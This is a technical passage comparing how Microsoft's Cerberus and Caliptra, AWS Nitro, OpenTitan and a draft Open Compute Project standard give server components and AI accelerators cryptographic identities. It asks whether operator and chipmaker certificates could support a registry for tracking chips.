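When Microsoft announced Cerberus, Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Designing Open Source Data Center Security Chip* (2017) likened it to Titan, which the article described as proprietary. Cerberus was open from its first draft. Less than three years later, Vaid (2020) announced in *Accelerating open source and hardware innovation to meet data and security demands* that Microsoft was also releasing the firmware source code, tools and reference architecture. Vaid named Intel, AMD, Broadcom, Nuvoton, Mellanox and NXP as partners, and expected products with Cerberus support to reach the market that year.

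A component maker can therefore build Cerberus support into a network card or disk, and a rival operator can make its own version of the platform chip. Researchers can also look for flaws in the published code, which they can't do with Titan's private firmware.

Publishing the design doesn't let anyone else issue Azure identities. If another company built a working Cerberus chip, its certificates would trace back to whichever authority that company chose, so Azure could reject the chip even if its circuits and firmware were identical to Microsoft's. An outsider who has read all the source code still needs Microsoft's root certificate to recognise an Azure Cerberus chip, and Microsoft's records to learn which server it is in.

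### What Microsoft uses now

Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, and Bryan Kelly, who works on Azure hardware, wrote in 2022 that Azure used Cerberus to protect BMC firmware. Microsoft's documentation still describes Cerberus in the present tense. *Microsoft Azure Security*, a set of personal notes from 2026, says Cerberus is widespread on Azure motherboards but gives no figures.

Microsoft has also developed newer parts that do similar work, including Hydra, a security-focused BMC designed with Nuvoton, which also makes OpenTitan chips. Hydra has a root of trust in the same silicon as the BMC. This root of trust controls which of the server's interfaces the BMC can use, and can grant temporary access to a debugging interface after the BMC has attested. Russinovich and Kelly explained that a BMC needed a secure link to an external root of trust to guard against administrators with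 physical access, which suggests they expected Hydra to work alongside a chip like Cerberus.

More recent descriptions leave it unclear what happened to Cerberus in newer servers. Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems* (August 2025) places Hydra in a part called the Datacenter Secure Control Module and doesn't mention Cerberus. A separate controller, Azure Boost, manages the server's access to Azure and admits only systems with an approved security configuration. Kelly's conference slides, *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (2025), call the control module a "Platform Root-of-Trust", the role Cerberus has in the published specification. Microsoft may have replaced the Cerberus chip, or moved the chip or its functions into the module.

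Vaid described the module as a standard part that holds the BMC, the root of trust and the boot flash, while the processors and memory stay on the main board. Different companies could fit their own modules to the same board. If someone moved a module to another server, any identity on it would move too, while the original processors and accelerators stayed behind. Vaid also planned to add a control module to a shared specification for accelerator systems. That could give a group of accelerators its own machine identity, but it wouldn't identify each accelerator.

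### The move to Caliptra

Microsoft also works on Caliptra, a root of trust that Google uses inside chips too. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA announced it together in 2022. Its purpose overlaps with Cerberus's, but Russinovich and Kelly describe its identity as the device manufacturer's. If an NVIDIA GPU contained Caliptra, NVIDIA would be the natural signer, even if the GPU was in a Microsoft server.

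The operator can still approve the firmware on a chip that the manufacturer vouches for. *Caliptra 2.1* (October 2025), a post by Kelly, describes ownership transfer, which lets a device's owner endorse the code it runs. According to the post, the complete Caliptra subsystem has about 1.64 million logic gates. That is small beside an AI chip with tens of billions of transistors, so size is unlikely to stop a chipmaker from giving every accelerator its own root of trust.

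Caliptra's developers were responding to the mixture of root-of-trust designs in servers, where some components had none at all. In their Hot Chips slides (2023), they called this variety a massive drain on operations. A common design makes it easier to check components in the same way, but it doesn't give them a common signing authority, so a registry would still have to recognise each manufacturer's root certificate.

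It is hard to tell how far the change has gone. Kelly's post reports broad adoption since Caliptra 1.0 but doesn't name any chips. *Microsoft Azure Security* says the first chips containing Caliptra were only beginning to appear in 2026. In April 2026, Russinovich listed open silicon roots of trust and secure control modules among the parts of Azure's chain of trust, but didn't say how many servers had either.

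### NVIDIA GPUs and Maia chips

Microsoft has disclosed little about how Cerberus applies to AI accelerators. The 2017 draft covered only motherboard firmware, and Microsoft listed GPUs among the components it hoped to cover later. According to Microsoft's current documentation, Cerberus measurements can validate the integrity of "all peripherals", such as network cards and systems-on-a-chip (chips that combine several functions). An accelerator could count as a system-on-a-chip, but the documentation doesn't name accelerators.

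Azure rents out confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA H100 GPUs, and Kelly's slides list these machines as generally available. The slides don't connect the GPUs to the control module or to any certificate from Microsoft, so they don't show whether Azure's platform root of trust challenges each GPU, or whether Microsoft records which GPU is in which server.

Maia is Microsoft's own line of accelerators, so Microsoft could sign for these chips as both their designer and their operator. Microsoft's *Maia 200* (January 2026) says that the newest Maia chip gets its security and management features through integration with Azure's control plane, the software that runs the cloud. Each chip may have its own key, or Azure may identify only the server and manage the accelerators through it. Microsoft hasn't disclosed which, so a registry could not determine from a valid Cerberus certificate alone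 how many Maia chips a server contained.

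## AWS Nitro: a controller card that governs the server

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers through a service called EC2 and calls each rented computer an instance. An instance is usually a virtual machine, and several can share one physical server. Nitro is the hardware and software that AWS uses to run instances. It consists of expansion cards, a security chip on the server's main board, and the Nitro Hypervisor, a small program that divides the server among virtual machines. According to *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026), AWS launched Nitro in 2017, and every EC2 instance now runs on it.

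AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* places the server's root of trust in the main Nitro card, called the Nitro Controller. The Nitro Security Chip extends the controller's authority to the main board, which holds the processors that run customers' work. The chip is easy to mistake for the root of trust, partly because AWS has labelled it that way. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a much less detailed set of slides by an Amazon vice president, puts the words "Hardware root of trust" under the chip.

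For tracking, this means any lasting hardware identity in Nitro would most naturally belong to a card, not to the board beside it. AWS's Mac instances are an extreme example. The controller shares a metal case with a Mac Mini and connects to it over Thunderbolt, so the root of trust and the computer it governs are separate machines from different companies.

### How a Nitro server starts

The controller keeps the firmware for the whole server on an encrypted solid-state drive. A trusted platform module (TPM), a standard security chip that stores keys and measurements, helps protect the drive's encryption key. AWS describes the following order for the most recent hardware:

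1. The controller's main chip runs code from its boot ROM, which nobody can change after manufacture.
2. That code measures and checks the early firmware in the controller's own flash memory.
3. If nothing has changed, keys locked in the TPM unlock further keys, which decrypt the data the controller needs to continue. If something has changed, the data stays encrypted and AWS takes the server out of service.
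4. The controller checks the firmware of the main processors, the BMC and the rest of the system.
5. The controller instructs the security chip to release the processors and the BMC from reset. They start from the firmware it has just checked.
6. If the server will host virtual machines, the controller supplies the hypervisor by presenting itself to the main board as a read-only boot drive.

Like Titan, the Nitro Controller holds a processor in reset until it has checked the firmware, but it also stores the firmware and manages the server afterwards. AWS has used formal methods, which rely on mathematical proof, to check how the boot ROM's code behaves.

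The security chip keeps working while the server is running. It intercepts attempts to write to the board's permanent memory, and it sits between the BMC and the main processor so that the controller can block traffic between them. This matters most for bare-metal instances, where the customer gets the whole main board with no hypervisor. The customer's software controls the processors but can't rewrite their firmware.

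### What AWS publishes about the card's identity

EC2's control plane is the set of services that send servers commands, such as to start or stop an instance. AWS describes the Nitro Controller as the only gateway between a server and the control plane. The controller cryptographically authenticates every request, checks that the sender is authorized to make it, and logs the action. Each control-plane service has permission only for the operations it needs. AWS has proved that the code that reads these requests has no memory-safety errors for any network input.

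This describes how a controller recognises the control plane, but AWS doesn't explain how the control plane recognises a controller. AWS presumably gives each controller some credential, since otherwise an impostor could pose as a server and receive customers' work. But it hasn't published whether each controller has a permanent private key, which authority certifies it, or when in manufacturing that happens. Google has published all of this for Titan.

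The card's TPM could provide an identity, because TPMs normally contain a unique key, but AWS mentions the TPM only in connection with starting the card and protecting the drive. AWS's *FIPS 140-2 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2020), which covers the cryptographic engine in an older Nitro card, lists encryption, hashing and message authentication but no signature algorithm. The card could still have a signing key elsewhere, because the policy covers only the engine and its software library.

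So a registry can't currently request and check a Nitro card's certificate. AWS does offer customers two kinds of signed attestation document, one for enclaves and one for whole instances.

### Attestation documents for enclaves

A Nitro Enclave is a small, isolated virtual machine that takes its processors and memory from a parent instance. It has no network connection or permanent storage and can communicate only with its parent. Customers use enclaves to handle secrets, such as payment details, that they want to keep from their own administrators.

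An enclave can request an attestation document from the hypervisor. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* calls the hypervisor the root of trust for these documents, which adds to the confusion over the term but is compatible with the controller being the root of trust for the server. The controller loads the hypervisor, which then measures the enclave and produces the signed document.

The main measurement covers the enclave's whole image. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), an analysis by a security firm, gives the calculation as

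PCR0 = hash(48 zero bytes, hash(kernel, command line, all file archives)).

PCR stands for platform configuration register, the usual name for a register that stores measurements. The zeros are the register's starting value, so this is the same operation that Cerberus uses to add a measurement. Trail of Bits noticed that the inner hash is taken over the joined parts of the image with nothing marking where each part ends, so someone could move bytes from the end of one file archive to the start of the next without changing PCR0. The firm knew of no way to exploit this, but it recommends also checking PCR1 and PCR2, which cover smaller groups of parts.

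The document has nine fields:

| Field | Contents | What it could identify |
|---|---|---|
| module_id | ID of the Nitro hypervisor module that issued the document | A hypervisor module |
| timestamp | When the hypervisor created the document | A moment |
| digest | The hash function, always SHA-384 | Nothing |
| pcrs | The measurements | Software, plus the parent instance and its permissions |
| certificate | Certificate for the key that signed the document | A short-lived signing key |
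| cabundle | Certificates leading up to the AWS root | AWS's authorities |
| public_key (optional) | A key for encrypting the reply | A key that the customer's software chose |
| user_data (optional) | Up to 1,024 bytes of any data | Whatever the customer's software puts there |
| nonce (optional) | The verifier's random number | The verifier's request |

A verifier checks the document by following the certificates in the bundle up to the AWS root. The bundle includes a copy of the root certificate, but the verifier should use the one AWS publishes, and Trail of Bits advises checking its hash.

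According to Gonzalez in *Validating attestation documents produced by AWS Nitro Enclaves*, the root certificate lasts 30 years, but the signing certificate expires three hours after AWS issues it. AWS doesn't publish a revocation list for this chain, and its *Nitro Enclaves Attestation Process* tells verifiers to turn off revocation checking. The signing certificate's short lifetime limits the damage from a stolen signing key, but not from a compromised certificate authority higher in the chain.

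A certificate that lasts three hours is long enough for a customer deciding whether to send a secret now, but a registry can't use its signing key as a lasting identifier. An auditor who opened a stored document the next day would find that its certificate had expired, and would have to check whether it had been valid at the time in the document's timestamp. An NVIDIA GPU's identity certificate, by contrast, may be valid until the year 9999.

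### Attestation documents for whole instances

Enclaves can't use GPUs, which makes them unsuitable for most AI work. In September 2025, AWS announced EC2 instance attestation, which covers whole instances, including those with GPUs and other AI chips (AWS, 2025). William Yap, an AWS product manager, said in a talk that customers wanted accelerators, networking and storage. An enclave with all of these would have been much like an ordinary instance, he explained, so AWS gave ordinary instances the features that people liked in enclaves (Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*, machine-made transcript).

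Instance attestation relies on NitroTPM, which AWS introduced in 2022. AWS's *NitroTPM for Amazon EC2 instances* describes it as a virtual device that behaves like a standard TPM. There is no separate NitroTPM chip for each customer. A customer who wants to keep an AI model's weights secret could use it as follows:

1. The customer builds a machine image, the file from which an instance starts, using tools that also calculate the measurements it should produce.
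2. The customer encrypts the weights, and sets a rule in AWS's key management service that only an instance with those measurements may decrypt them.
3. The instance starts. NitroTPM records a hash of the boot program in register 4 and a hash of its command line in register 12. The command line contains a hash of the main file system, so these two values cover all the software in the image.
4. Software in the instance creates a key pair and requests an attestation document containing the public key.
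5. The key service checks AWS's signature and compares the measurements with the rule. If they match, it encrypts its reply with the public key, so only that instance can read it.

A customer can use a verifier other than AWS's key service. That verifier should include a nonce, which AWS's key service doesn't use.

A NitroTPM attestation document has the same fields and AWS root certificate as an enclave's, except that NitroTPM's registers replace the enclave measurements. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* lists what each register covers. Registers 0 and 1 cover the earliest firmware, which AWS controls. AWS keeps their values constant so that it can update that firmware without breaking customers' rules, which means customers can't use them to learn which version is running. Register 6 is named "Host Platform Manufacturer Specifics", but AWS doesn't describe it as containing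 a serial number or anything else that would identify a server.

### An identity for the instance

None of the documented fields identifies a physical server, board or accelerator. The most likely candidate is module_id, which AWS defines only as the ID of the issuing hypervisor module. According to Gonzalez, the certificate also contains information about the issuing Nitro Security Module. An enclave's software requests attestation through this device, which is different from the Nitro Security Chip. AWS doesn't say that either value stays with one server or is linked to a hardware inventory.

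The enclave document identifies the rented instance by including a hash of the parent's instance ID. NitroTPM has a separate identifier called the endorsement key, a public key unique to each instance's NitroTPM. In May 2024, AWS began letting customers retrieve this key in every region except its two in China (AWS, 2024). The customer supplies an instance ID, and in the example in AWS's *Retrieve the public endorsement key for an EC2 instance*, the reply contains that ID and a public key but no certificate. The customer can link the key to the instance because the reply came from AWS's service, but an outsider who later received a copy of the key would have no signature to check.

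An instance also isn't tied to one kind of server. According to AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances*, a customer can change an instance to another type if the new type supports NitroTPM. An instance could therefore begin on a server with no accelerators and later move to one with eight GPUs, so its ID would be a good record of the rental but not of the chips used.

AWS advertises enclaves and NitroTPM as ways to "prove platform identity". In another talk from Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* transcripts, AWS engineer Alex Graf explained that only Nitro environments can use the signing key, so a valid document must come from one of them. The signature therefore identifies the platform as Nitro, not as a particular server. If a regulator collected a thousand valid documents, they could have come from a thousand servers, or from far fewer that each hosted many instances.

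The documents also require customers to trust AWS completely because, as Trail of Bits points out, AWS owns both the attestation key and the infrastructure. By contrast, in a cloud that uses Intel's SGX, which protects programs inside Intel processors, Intel holds the attestation key and the cloud company runs the machine.

### GPUs and Trainium chips under Nitro

AWS rents out NVIDIA's GPUs and its own accelerators, including Trainium. The AWS hypervisor assigns these devices to virtual machines and recovers from hardware errors. AWS must therefore track which accelerators a server has and which instance is using them, at least well enough to run the service. It hasn't disclosed what form these records take or whether they include NVIDIA's certificate for each GPU.

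The measurements in the attestation document describe the software that the instance started with. AWS doesn't document a register for an accelerator's identity or firmware, although Yap said in his talk that the GPU or AI chip is inside the instance's protected boundary. If AWS replaced a faulty GPU with another of the same model and the customer started the same image again, the measurements should be unchanged. Google's machine policies, by contrast, list the identity expected for each component they cover.

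AWS also doesn't offer these documents for every AI server. In April 2026 its list of supported types included instances with NVIDIA H100, B200 and B300 GPUs and with Trainium2, but not Trainium3 or the racks that combine NVIDIA's GPUs with NVIDIA's own processors (GB200 and GB300). Those racks still use Nitro; SiliconANGLE (2025) reported this for the GB300 systems. The list also covers only virtualised instances and excludes Outposts, the servers that AWS installs on customers' premises. Attestation has these gaps even though a speaker at the 2025 conference said that AWS had extended confidential computing to all its instance types.

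### The joint design with NVIDIA

AWS and NVIDIA announced a closer combination of their security systems in March 2024. Amazon's *AWS and NVIDIA extend collaboration to advance generative AI innovation* (2024) describes how it would protect a customer's model on GB200 hardware:

1. The customer encrypts the model's weights with a key under its own control in AWS's key service.
2. The customer starts an enclave from the instance that has the GB200.
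3. The key service passes the key to the enclave.
4. The enclave passes the key to the GB200, without exposing it to the customer's instance or to AWS staff.

The GB200 also encrypts traffic between GPUs within the system, and AWS's network hardware encrypts traffic between servers. AWSInsider's *How Nitro System Became the Key to AWS' AI Security Efforts* reported that AWS planned to support the same encrypted flow on Trainium2.

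Step 4 could link an AWS identity to an NVIDIA identity, since the enclave can prove its identity with a document signed by AWS and the GPU with a certificate signed by NVIDIA. In a careful design, the enclave would check the GPU's certificate before giving it the key, but the announcement doesn't mention such a check or any lasting record that connects the two identities. It is also unclear whether AWS released the design in this form. In late 2025, Graf told customers that enclaves couldn't use GPUs and recommended instance attestation.

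A customer could link the two identities itself, using the optional fields in AWS's attestation document. A verifier would send a nonce to software in the instance, which would pass it to the GPU and get back a report signed through NVIDIA's certificate chain. The software would then put a hash of that report in user_data and request an attestation document with the same nonce. The verifier would check the GPU's report against NVIDIA's root and the AWS document against AWS's root, then confirm that the hash in user_data matched the report.

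This would work only if the GPU were set up to give NVIDIA's evidence to the customer. It would also depend on the software, since a malicious program could fetch a report from a GPU in another building and put its hash in the document. The verifier would therefore need to recognise the instance's measurements as those of a program that requests reports only from its own GPUs. Even then, the result would link a GPU to an instance at one moment, not to a particular server. AWS's instructions for its attestation documents include no such procedure, and AWS has published no other way to bind an accelerator's certificate to a Nitro identity.

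### What changed in 2026

AWS's 2026 additions didn't fill this gap. Wilson describes the Nitro Isolation Engine, which enforces the separation between virtual machines and comes with 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof. It gives customers stronger grounds to believe that other people on the same server can't read their data, but it doesn't identify the server.

AWS announced the Nitro v7 card in December. According to Haranas (2026), *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, mainly described its speed of up to 1.6 terabits per second, four times that of the previous version. AWS's new NVIDIA Vera Rubin servers use this card. Garman also said that AWS plans to deploy two million more NVIDIA GPUs over the next two years, so many more chips will depend on Nitro, even if AWS doesn't change what it publishes about their identity.

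Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design group, makes both Trainium and the Nitro hardware, so Amazon could sign as both designer and operator, like Google with its TPUs. AWS hasn't published a certificate chain for individual Trainium chips, but as long as it owns all of them, it can rely on its own records of each server instead.

That is about to change. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive has said the company will start selling Trainium3 to outside buyers next year. A buyer might install the chip in a server without a Nitro Controller, and AWS's control plane might never communicate with it. AWS's records could show that the chip was sold, but unless the chip has its own key and certificate, a later inspector could not cryptographically confirm that it was the one AWS sold.

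## The case for operators certifying chips on top of the chipmaker

Titan, Cerberus and Nitro mostly identify the operator's own chips and cards. To vouch for another company's GPU, an operator needs a way to certify a key inside that chip. The Open Compute Project is drafting a standard for this, called Device Identity Provisioning. Its four named contributors work for AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom, so employees of accelerator vendors helped write it.

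Under the draft, the chipmaker's certificate stays on the chip. The operator checks it when the chip arrives, then issues another certificate that leads to the operator's own root. The operator's systems can then rely on that root, and anyone who prefers to rely on the chipmaker can still request the chipmaker's certificate. A customer who leases the chip (a "tenant" in the draft) can add a certificate too.

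The draft is about running data centres and doesn't mention export controls or registries. But people who want a registry to use both kinds of certificate can cite it, because it explains how one chip can carry both and why operators might want that for their own purposes.

### Why an operator would want its own certificate

One reason for operators to certify chips themselves is that it simplifies verification. A large operator buys processors, network cards, disks and accelerators from many companies, each with its own root certificate. Google's machine policies specify a root for each part they cover, and Cerberus's manifests can list trusted roots for each type of component. If the operator certifies every part itself, its verifiers need only one root. A regulator, however, would have to keep track of an extra root for every operator.

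An operator certificate also limits the damage if someone compromises the chipmaker's authority. Suppose thieves steal a chipmaker's signing key in 2028 and use it to certify counterfeit GPUs. A verifier that trusts the chipmaker's root would accept the counterfeits, but one that trusts only the operator's root would reject them and still accept the GPUs that the operator enrolled in 2027. The operator had to trust the chipmaker's authority only when it enrolled each GPU. Because this protection covers only GPUs already enrolled, the operator would need another way to check new deliveries.

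The draft's next reason concerns theft from the supply chain. Someone might extract a chip's built-in secret before the chip reaches its buyer, and then impersonate it. Caliptra, the root of trust that Google, Microsoft, AMD and NVIDIA announced together, has a defence against this. It has 32 bytes of one-time fuses that the owner can fill with random bits after delivery. According to the specification from CHIPS Alliance (2024), the open-source hardware group that maintains Caliptra, the chip derives an initial key and a local key. In simplified form:

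initial key = KDF(factory secret)

local key = KDF(factory secret, owner's random bits)

A thief with the factory secret can work out the initial key but not the local key. If the operator certifies the local key, the thief can't impersonate the chip to the operator's verifiers. The thief could still fool anyone who relies on the chipmaker's certificate alone.

This defence fails if the thief reads the fuses after the owner has filled them, for example while the chip is away for repair. It also works best for the first owner. CHIPS Alliance doesn't generally expect a second-hand buyer to find enough unused fuses to program every slot, or even one. Such a buyer can still use the chip's local key but may be unable to create a new one.

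Lastly, an operator can tie its certificate to a particular configuration by choosing which key to certify. Caliptra chips have four main keys:

| Key | What the chip derives it from | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial key | The factory secret | Nothing |
| Local key | The factory secret and the owner's fuses | An owner filling more fuses |
| First-firmware key | All of the above, plus the first replaceable firmware, the chip's security state and the owner's firmware-signing key | A change to any of these |
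| Runtime key | All of the above, plus the main firmware | A change to any of these |

The draft describes a tenant who certifies a key that depends on the first firmware and the owner's configuration. If the operator changes either, the chip can no longer produce that key, and the tenant's certificate stops working. The tenant learns of the change without comparing measurements.

The draft calls this deactivation and warns that it differs from revocation, because restoring the old configuration also restores the key. An operator could run different firmware overnight and restore the original by morning, and the tenant's certificate would work again. A registry would do better to use the initial key or the local key, since firmware updates don't affect either.

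### How a chip proves that a key is its own

Before certifying a key, the operator must be sure that the key is inside the chip. SPDM version 1.3 already includes a command for getting a certificate signing request from a device. The request contains a public key and a signature made with the matching private key. The signature proves that someone has the private key, but not where the key is. An attacker who controlled the server's BMC could intercept the command and reply with a request generated on a laptop, and the operator would then certify the laptop's key as the GPU's.

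The draft solves this by having the device put the request in a signed envelope. The operator specifies the key it wants to certify, chooses an existing certificate chain to back the envelope's signature, and sends a 32-byte nonce. The device returns the envelope with the request, the same nonce, and labels identifying what it derives the key from, such as the owner's fuses or the first firmware. The operator can check the signature against a root it already trusts, usually the chipmaker's.

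Some devices can't sign a request with certain keys, including the local key. The draft lets these devices fill the request's signature field with zeros, which leaves the operator with only the envelope's signature to check. The operator must then rely on the firmware to report correctly that the chip has the private key, which is risky unless the operator has already checked the firmware's measurements.

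The device stores the new certificate in one of SPDM's eight numbered slots. CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* gives Caliptra's default layout:

- Slot 0 holds the chipmaker's chain, and nobody can change it.
- Slot 1 is unused.
- Slot 2 is for the owner.
- Slot 3 is for the tenant.

A verifier selects a slot when it asks the chip to attest, so verifiers with different roots can use the same chip.

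The chip also has to control who can write to each slot. Otherwise an attacker could install a false certificate, overwrite a genuine one, or wear out the flash memory by writing to it repeatedly. The owner and tenant therefore each have a credential that authorises changes to their own slot. CHIPS Alliance decided against installing every certificate in a secure room and then locking the chip, because chips change owners and tenants usually install their certificates while the chip is in a working data centre.

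The operator doesn't have to certify every key in the chip. Fabrizio Damato of AMD posted a longer version of the procedure on GitHub, *Device Identity Provisioning* (fdamato, 2025). A reviewer there pointed out that the operator supplies only the upper part of the certificate chain, from its root down to the key it has certified. The chip has to attach the certificates for its lower keys, which it generates itself.

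### One GPU with two certificates

Suppose a chipmaker builds Caliptra into a GPU, and an operator buys one. Following the draft and CHIPS Alliance's guidance, the operator could enrol it like this:

1. The operator's enrolment service sends the GPU a nonce and selects slot 0. It checks the reply against the chipmaker's root, checks for revocation, and compares the firmware measurements with the values the chipmaker published.
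2. Staff confirm that the GPU's serial number matches the delivery record and that the GPU is in the right server.
3. The service tells the GPU to fill some of its owner fuses with random bits and restart. The GPU now has a new local key, which it certifies with its initial key.
4. The service asks which keys and slots are available. The GPU replies that key 1 is its local key and that slot 2 belongs to the owner.
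5. The service sends a new nonce and asks for a signed request for key 1. The GPU returns its local public key and the nonce in an envelope signed with its runtime key, whose certificate chain leads to the chipmaker's root.
6. The service checks the envelope, and the operator's authority signs a certificate for the local public key.
7. The service uses the owner's credential to write the new certificate to slot 2.
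8. The service reads the certificate back and asks the GPU to attest using slot 2.

Step 2 is there because someone who had stolen the factory secret could pass step 1 from another building, then offer their own local key in step 5. CHIPS Alliance therefore says that the initial key can't be the owner's only evidence that a local key is genuine, and that enrolment must withstand remote tampering with its messages.

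A year later, two verifiers query the GPU. The operator's job scheduler selects slot 2 because it trusts the operator's root. A government inspector selects slot 0 because the inspector has the chipmaker's root and would rather not rely on the operator. Each sends a nonce and receives a signed reply, with one of these certificate chains:

| Level | Inspector's chain (slot 0) | Scheduler's chain (slot 2) |
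|---|---|---|
| Root | Chipmaker | Operator |
| Initial key | Certified by the chipmaker | Not in this chain |
| Local key | Certified by the initial key | Certified by the operator |
| First-firmware key | Certified by the local key | Certified by the local key |
| Runtime key | Certified by the first-firmware key | Certified by the first-firmware key |

Either chain may also include intermediate authorities just below the root. The draft doesn't require the chip to store their certificates, so the verifier may have to get them from the chipmaker or the operator.

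The local public key is the strongest link between the two chains, because it appears in both and only this GPU should have the matching private key. The GPU also puts its manufacturer's serial number in every certificate it generates, which makes the GPU easy to look up in a list, though the number proves nothing by itself. A third link is the signed envelope from step 5, which connects the local key to the chipmaker's root and remains available when the GPU isn't.

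### What the enrolment record preserves

Anyone who can query both slots on a running GPU can compare the two chains, but nobody can query a GPU that is broken, missing or in storage. A regulator might have the chipmaker's list of initial keys and the data centre's list of operator certificates. Without the enrolment record, the regulator might be unable to match the two lists, and could count one GPU twice or fail to notice that one was missing.

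The same problem can arise with a working GPU that has been sold. If the new owner fills more fuses, the GPU gets a new local key and can no longer use the one the first operator certified. Only a record made at enrolment would then show that the old certificate belonged to that GPU.

The operator's record of a GPU's local key matters most when someone has stolen the factory secret. The thief can use the initial key to certify a false local key, giving an impostor a slot 0 chain that looks as valid as the real GPU's. An inspector would see two devices with the same initial identity and couldn't tell from their certificates which one was genuine. The operator could, if it had recorded the local key during a careful enrolment. CHIPS Alliance tells owners to register that key and not to accept any other key certified by the initial key unless the chip goes through enrolment again.

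The best argument for using operator certificates in a registry is that the operator had the chip in its possession on a known date, so its record contains evidence that the chipmaker's certificate can't provide. A useful record would include the chipmaker's certificate, the operator's certificate, the signed envelope with its nonce, and the date. The draft doesn't require operators to keep any of this or show it to anyone.

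### The same method in network switches

Owners of network switches already have a similar procedure. OpenConfig's *TPM Enrollment and Attestation of Networking Devices for Device Owners* describes how an owner can replace a vendor's certificates with its own. Mahabaleshwar (2026) describes support for it on Arista's switches, including a way to replace the owner's certificates later.

The switch arrives with two vendor certificates, one for attestation and one for connecting to other systems. The owner's enrolment service checks both against the vendor's root and confirms that they contain the same serial number. The owner's certificate authority then certifies the same two public keys. Before saving the new certificates, the switch checks that their keys match those in the vendor certificates.

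OpenConfig also considered using the vendor's certificates as they were, which would have removed nearly all the enrolment work for the owner. It preferred owner certificates because the owner can then decide what they contain, when they expire and how to revoke them. The owner's attestation service also doesn't depend on the vendor's authority every time it checks a switch. The main drawback OpenConfig lists is that the owner must still trust the vendor to have set up the keys properly.

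OpenConfig has a different procedure for switches that arrive without these vendor certificates. The vendor supplies a list of the keys built into its security chips, and the owner looks up each switch's key by serial number. The owner then sends a challenge that only the chip with that key can answer. The owner must still trust the vendor about which key belongs to which switch.

Certifying the vendor's own keys makes the two identities easy to match, even years later, because both certificates contain the same public key. But it doesn't protect against someone who stole the key before delivery. Certifying a local key in a GPU protects against that theft but makes the enrolment record more important. An operator that wanted to help with tracking would have to decide whether key theft or reliance on the enrolment record worried it more.

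### OpenTitan's creator and owner identities

OpenTitan, the open-source root of trust that Google has been putting in its data centres, also allows for two authorities, the company that makes the chip (the "creator") and the company that uses it (the "owner"). OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes a separate identity for each.

The chip gets its creator identity during manufacturing, and the creator's certificate authority usually certifies that identity. When a company takes ownership, the chip generates an owner identity and certifies it with the creator identity. The owner's certificate authority can also certify the owner identity. A verifier can follow one certificate chain to the creator to check that the chip is authentic, or another to the owner.

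OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* shows how the chip links them:

owner's intermediate key = KDF(creator's root key, owner's secret and software value)

The chip derives the owner's other keys from this intermediate key. Since the creator's root key is one of the inputs, copying the owner's secret to another chip wouldn't reproduce those keys. The chip replaces the owner's secret whenever ownership changes, so each owner gets a new identity while the creator identity stays the same.

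A registry could use the creator identity to recognise the chip and the owner identity to tell who has it. According to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, either the creator or the previous owner must endorse a new owner's keys. A registry could ask to see that endorsement when a chip is sold.

OpenTitan expects an owner that uses its own certificate authority to keep a registry linking each creator identity to an owner identity, so that if the creator revokes a chip's certificate, the owner knows which of its own certificates to withdraw. The enrolment record preserves the same link for the GPU.

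However, an owner that updates the chip's early firmware may invalidate the creator identity and its certificate. OpenTitan warns that, without a registry shared between companies, the next owner has to trust whatever creator certificate the current owner provides. In a smuggling case, the current owner would have the most reason to lie.

Owner identities can also make a chip harder to track. OpenTitan intends the owner's certificate for the owner's own systems. For outside services, it lets software create further identities that look unrelated to the chip. OpenPRoT's *Attestation*, which documents open-source firmware for platform roots of trust, lists privacy from manufacturer tracking as a benefit of owner identities. An operator could use an owner identity to hide a chip's history from the chipmaker, so a registry that relied on both authorities would need a rule requiring operators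 to disclose the link between that identity and the chipmaker's.

OpenTitan is a separate security chip, so an accelerator designer would have to build a similar arrangement into the accelerator itself.

### Limits of the draft

An operator certificate is only as reliable as the enrolment it is based on. According to the draft, the operator must trust the chipmaker's authority when it issues the certificate. If the operator enrols a counterfeit chip by mistake, the chip gets a valid certificate, and verifiers that check only the operator's root will keep accepting it.

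The operator can reduce this risk by using its own evidence, such as the supply-chain and installation records that the Trusted Computing Group recommends checking. These records could expose a counterfeit even if its certificate passes every check.

The draft leaves revocation out of scope. A deactivated certificate can start working again, so an operator needs a separate way to cancel one permanently. Caliptra doesn't provide a general service for revoking local-key certificates either. CHIPS Alliance advises owners to keep a list of the certificates they still accept, or to revoke an authority higher up the chain, which would affect other chips too.

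The draft still lacked important parts in January 2026. The sections on finding a device's keys and on confidential computing contained only a note to fill them in. The sections on installing a certificate and requesting it during attestation named the SPDM features to use but left out the details.

Damato had tried to fill some of these gaps in an earlier proposal, *Expanding "Issuing and provisioning an identity certificate" in Device Identity Provisioning Specification* (Damato, 2025). He wrote that memory limits would leave room for only one tenant certificate at a time. A reviewer suggested that reports for confidential virtual machines should use the chipmaker's chain by default, with a separate command to switch to the operator's. Damato closed the proposal in October 2025 in favour of the longer one posted as fdamato.

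In May 2026, *device-identity-provisioning* (Damato, 2026) proposed a way for an operator to get a signed list of a device's keys and what each depends on. A June revision required the device to sign every reply, which had been optional. Reviewers then asked for more changes, including making the nonce compulsory and reconsidering how devices describe their keys. The proposal was still open then, so companies building to the draft could expect it to change.

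Hardware support is also limited. NVIDIA lets customers install their own certificate chains on the ConnectX-9 network card and on BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors. But NVIDIA's external roots of trust accept only NVIDIA's certificates. The SPDM commands that NVIDIA (2025) lists as supported for collecting measurements from its devices belong to version 1.1 of the protocol, whereas the draft needs version 1.3. None of them requests or installs an operator certificate.

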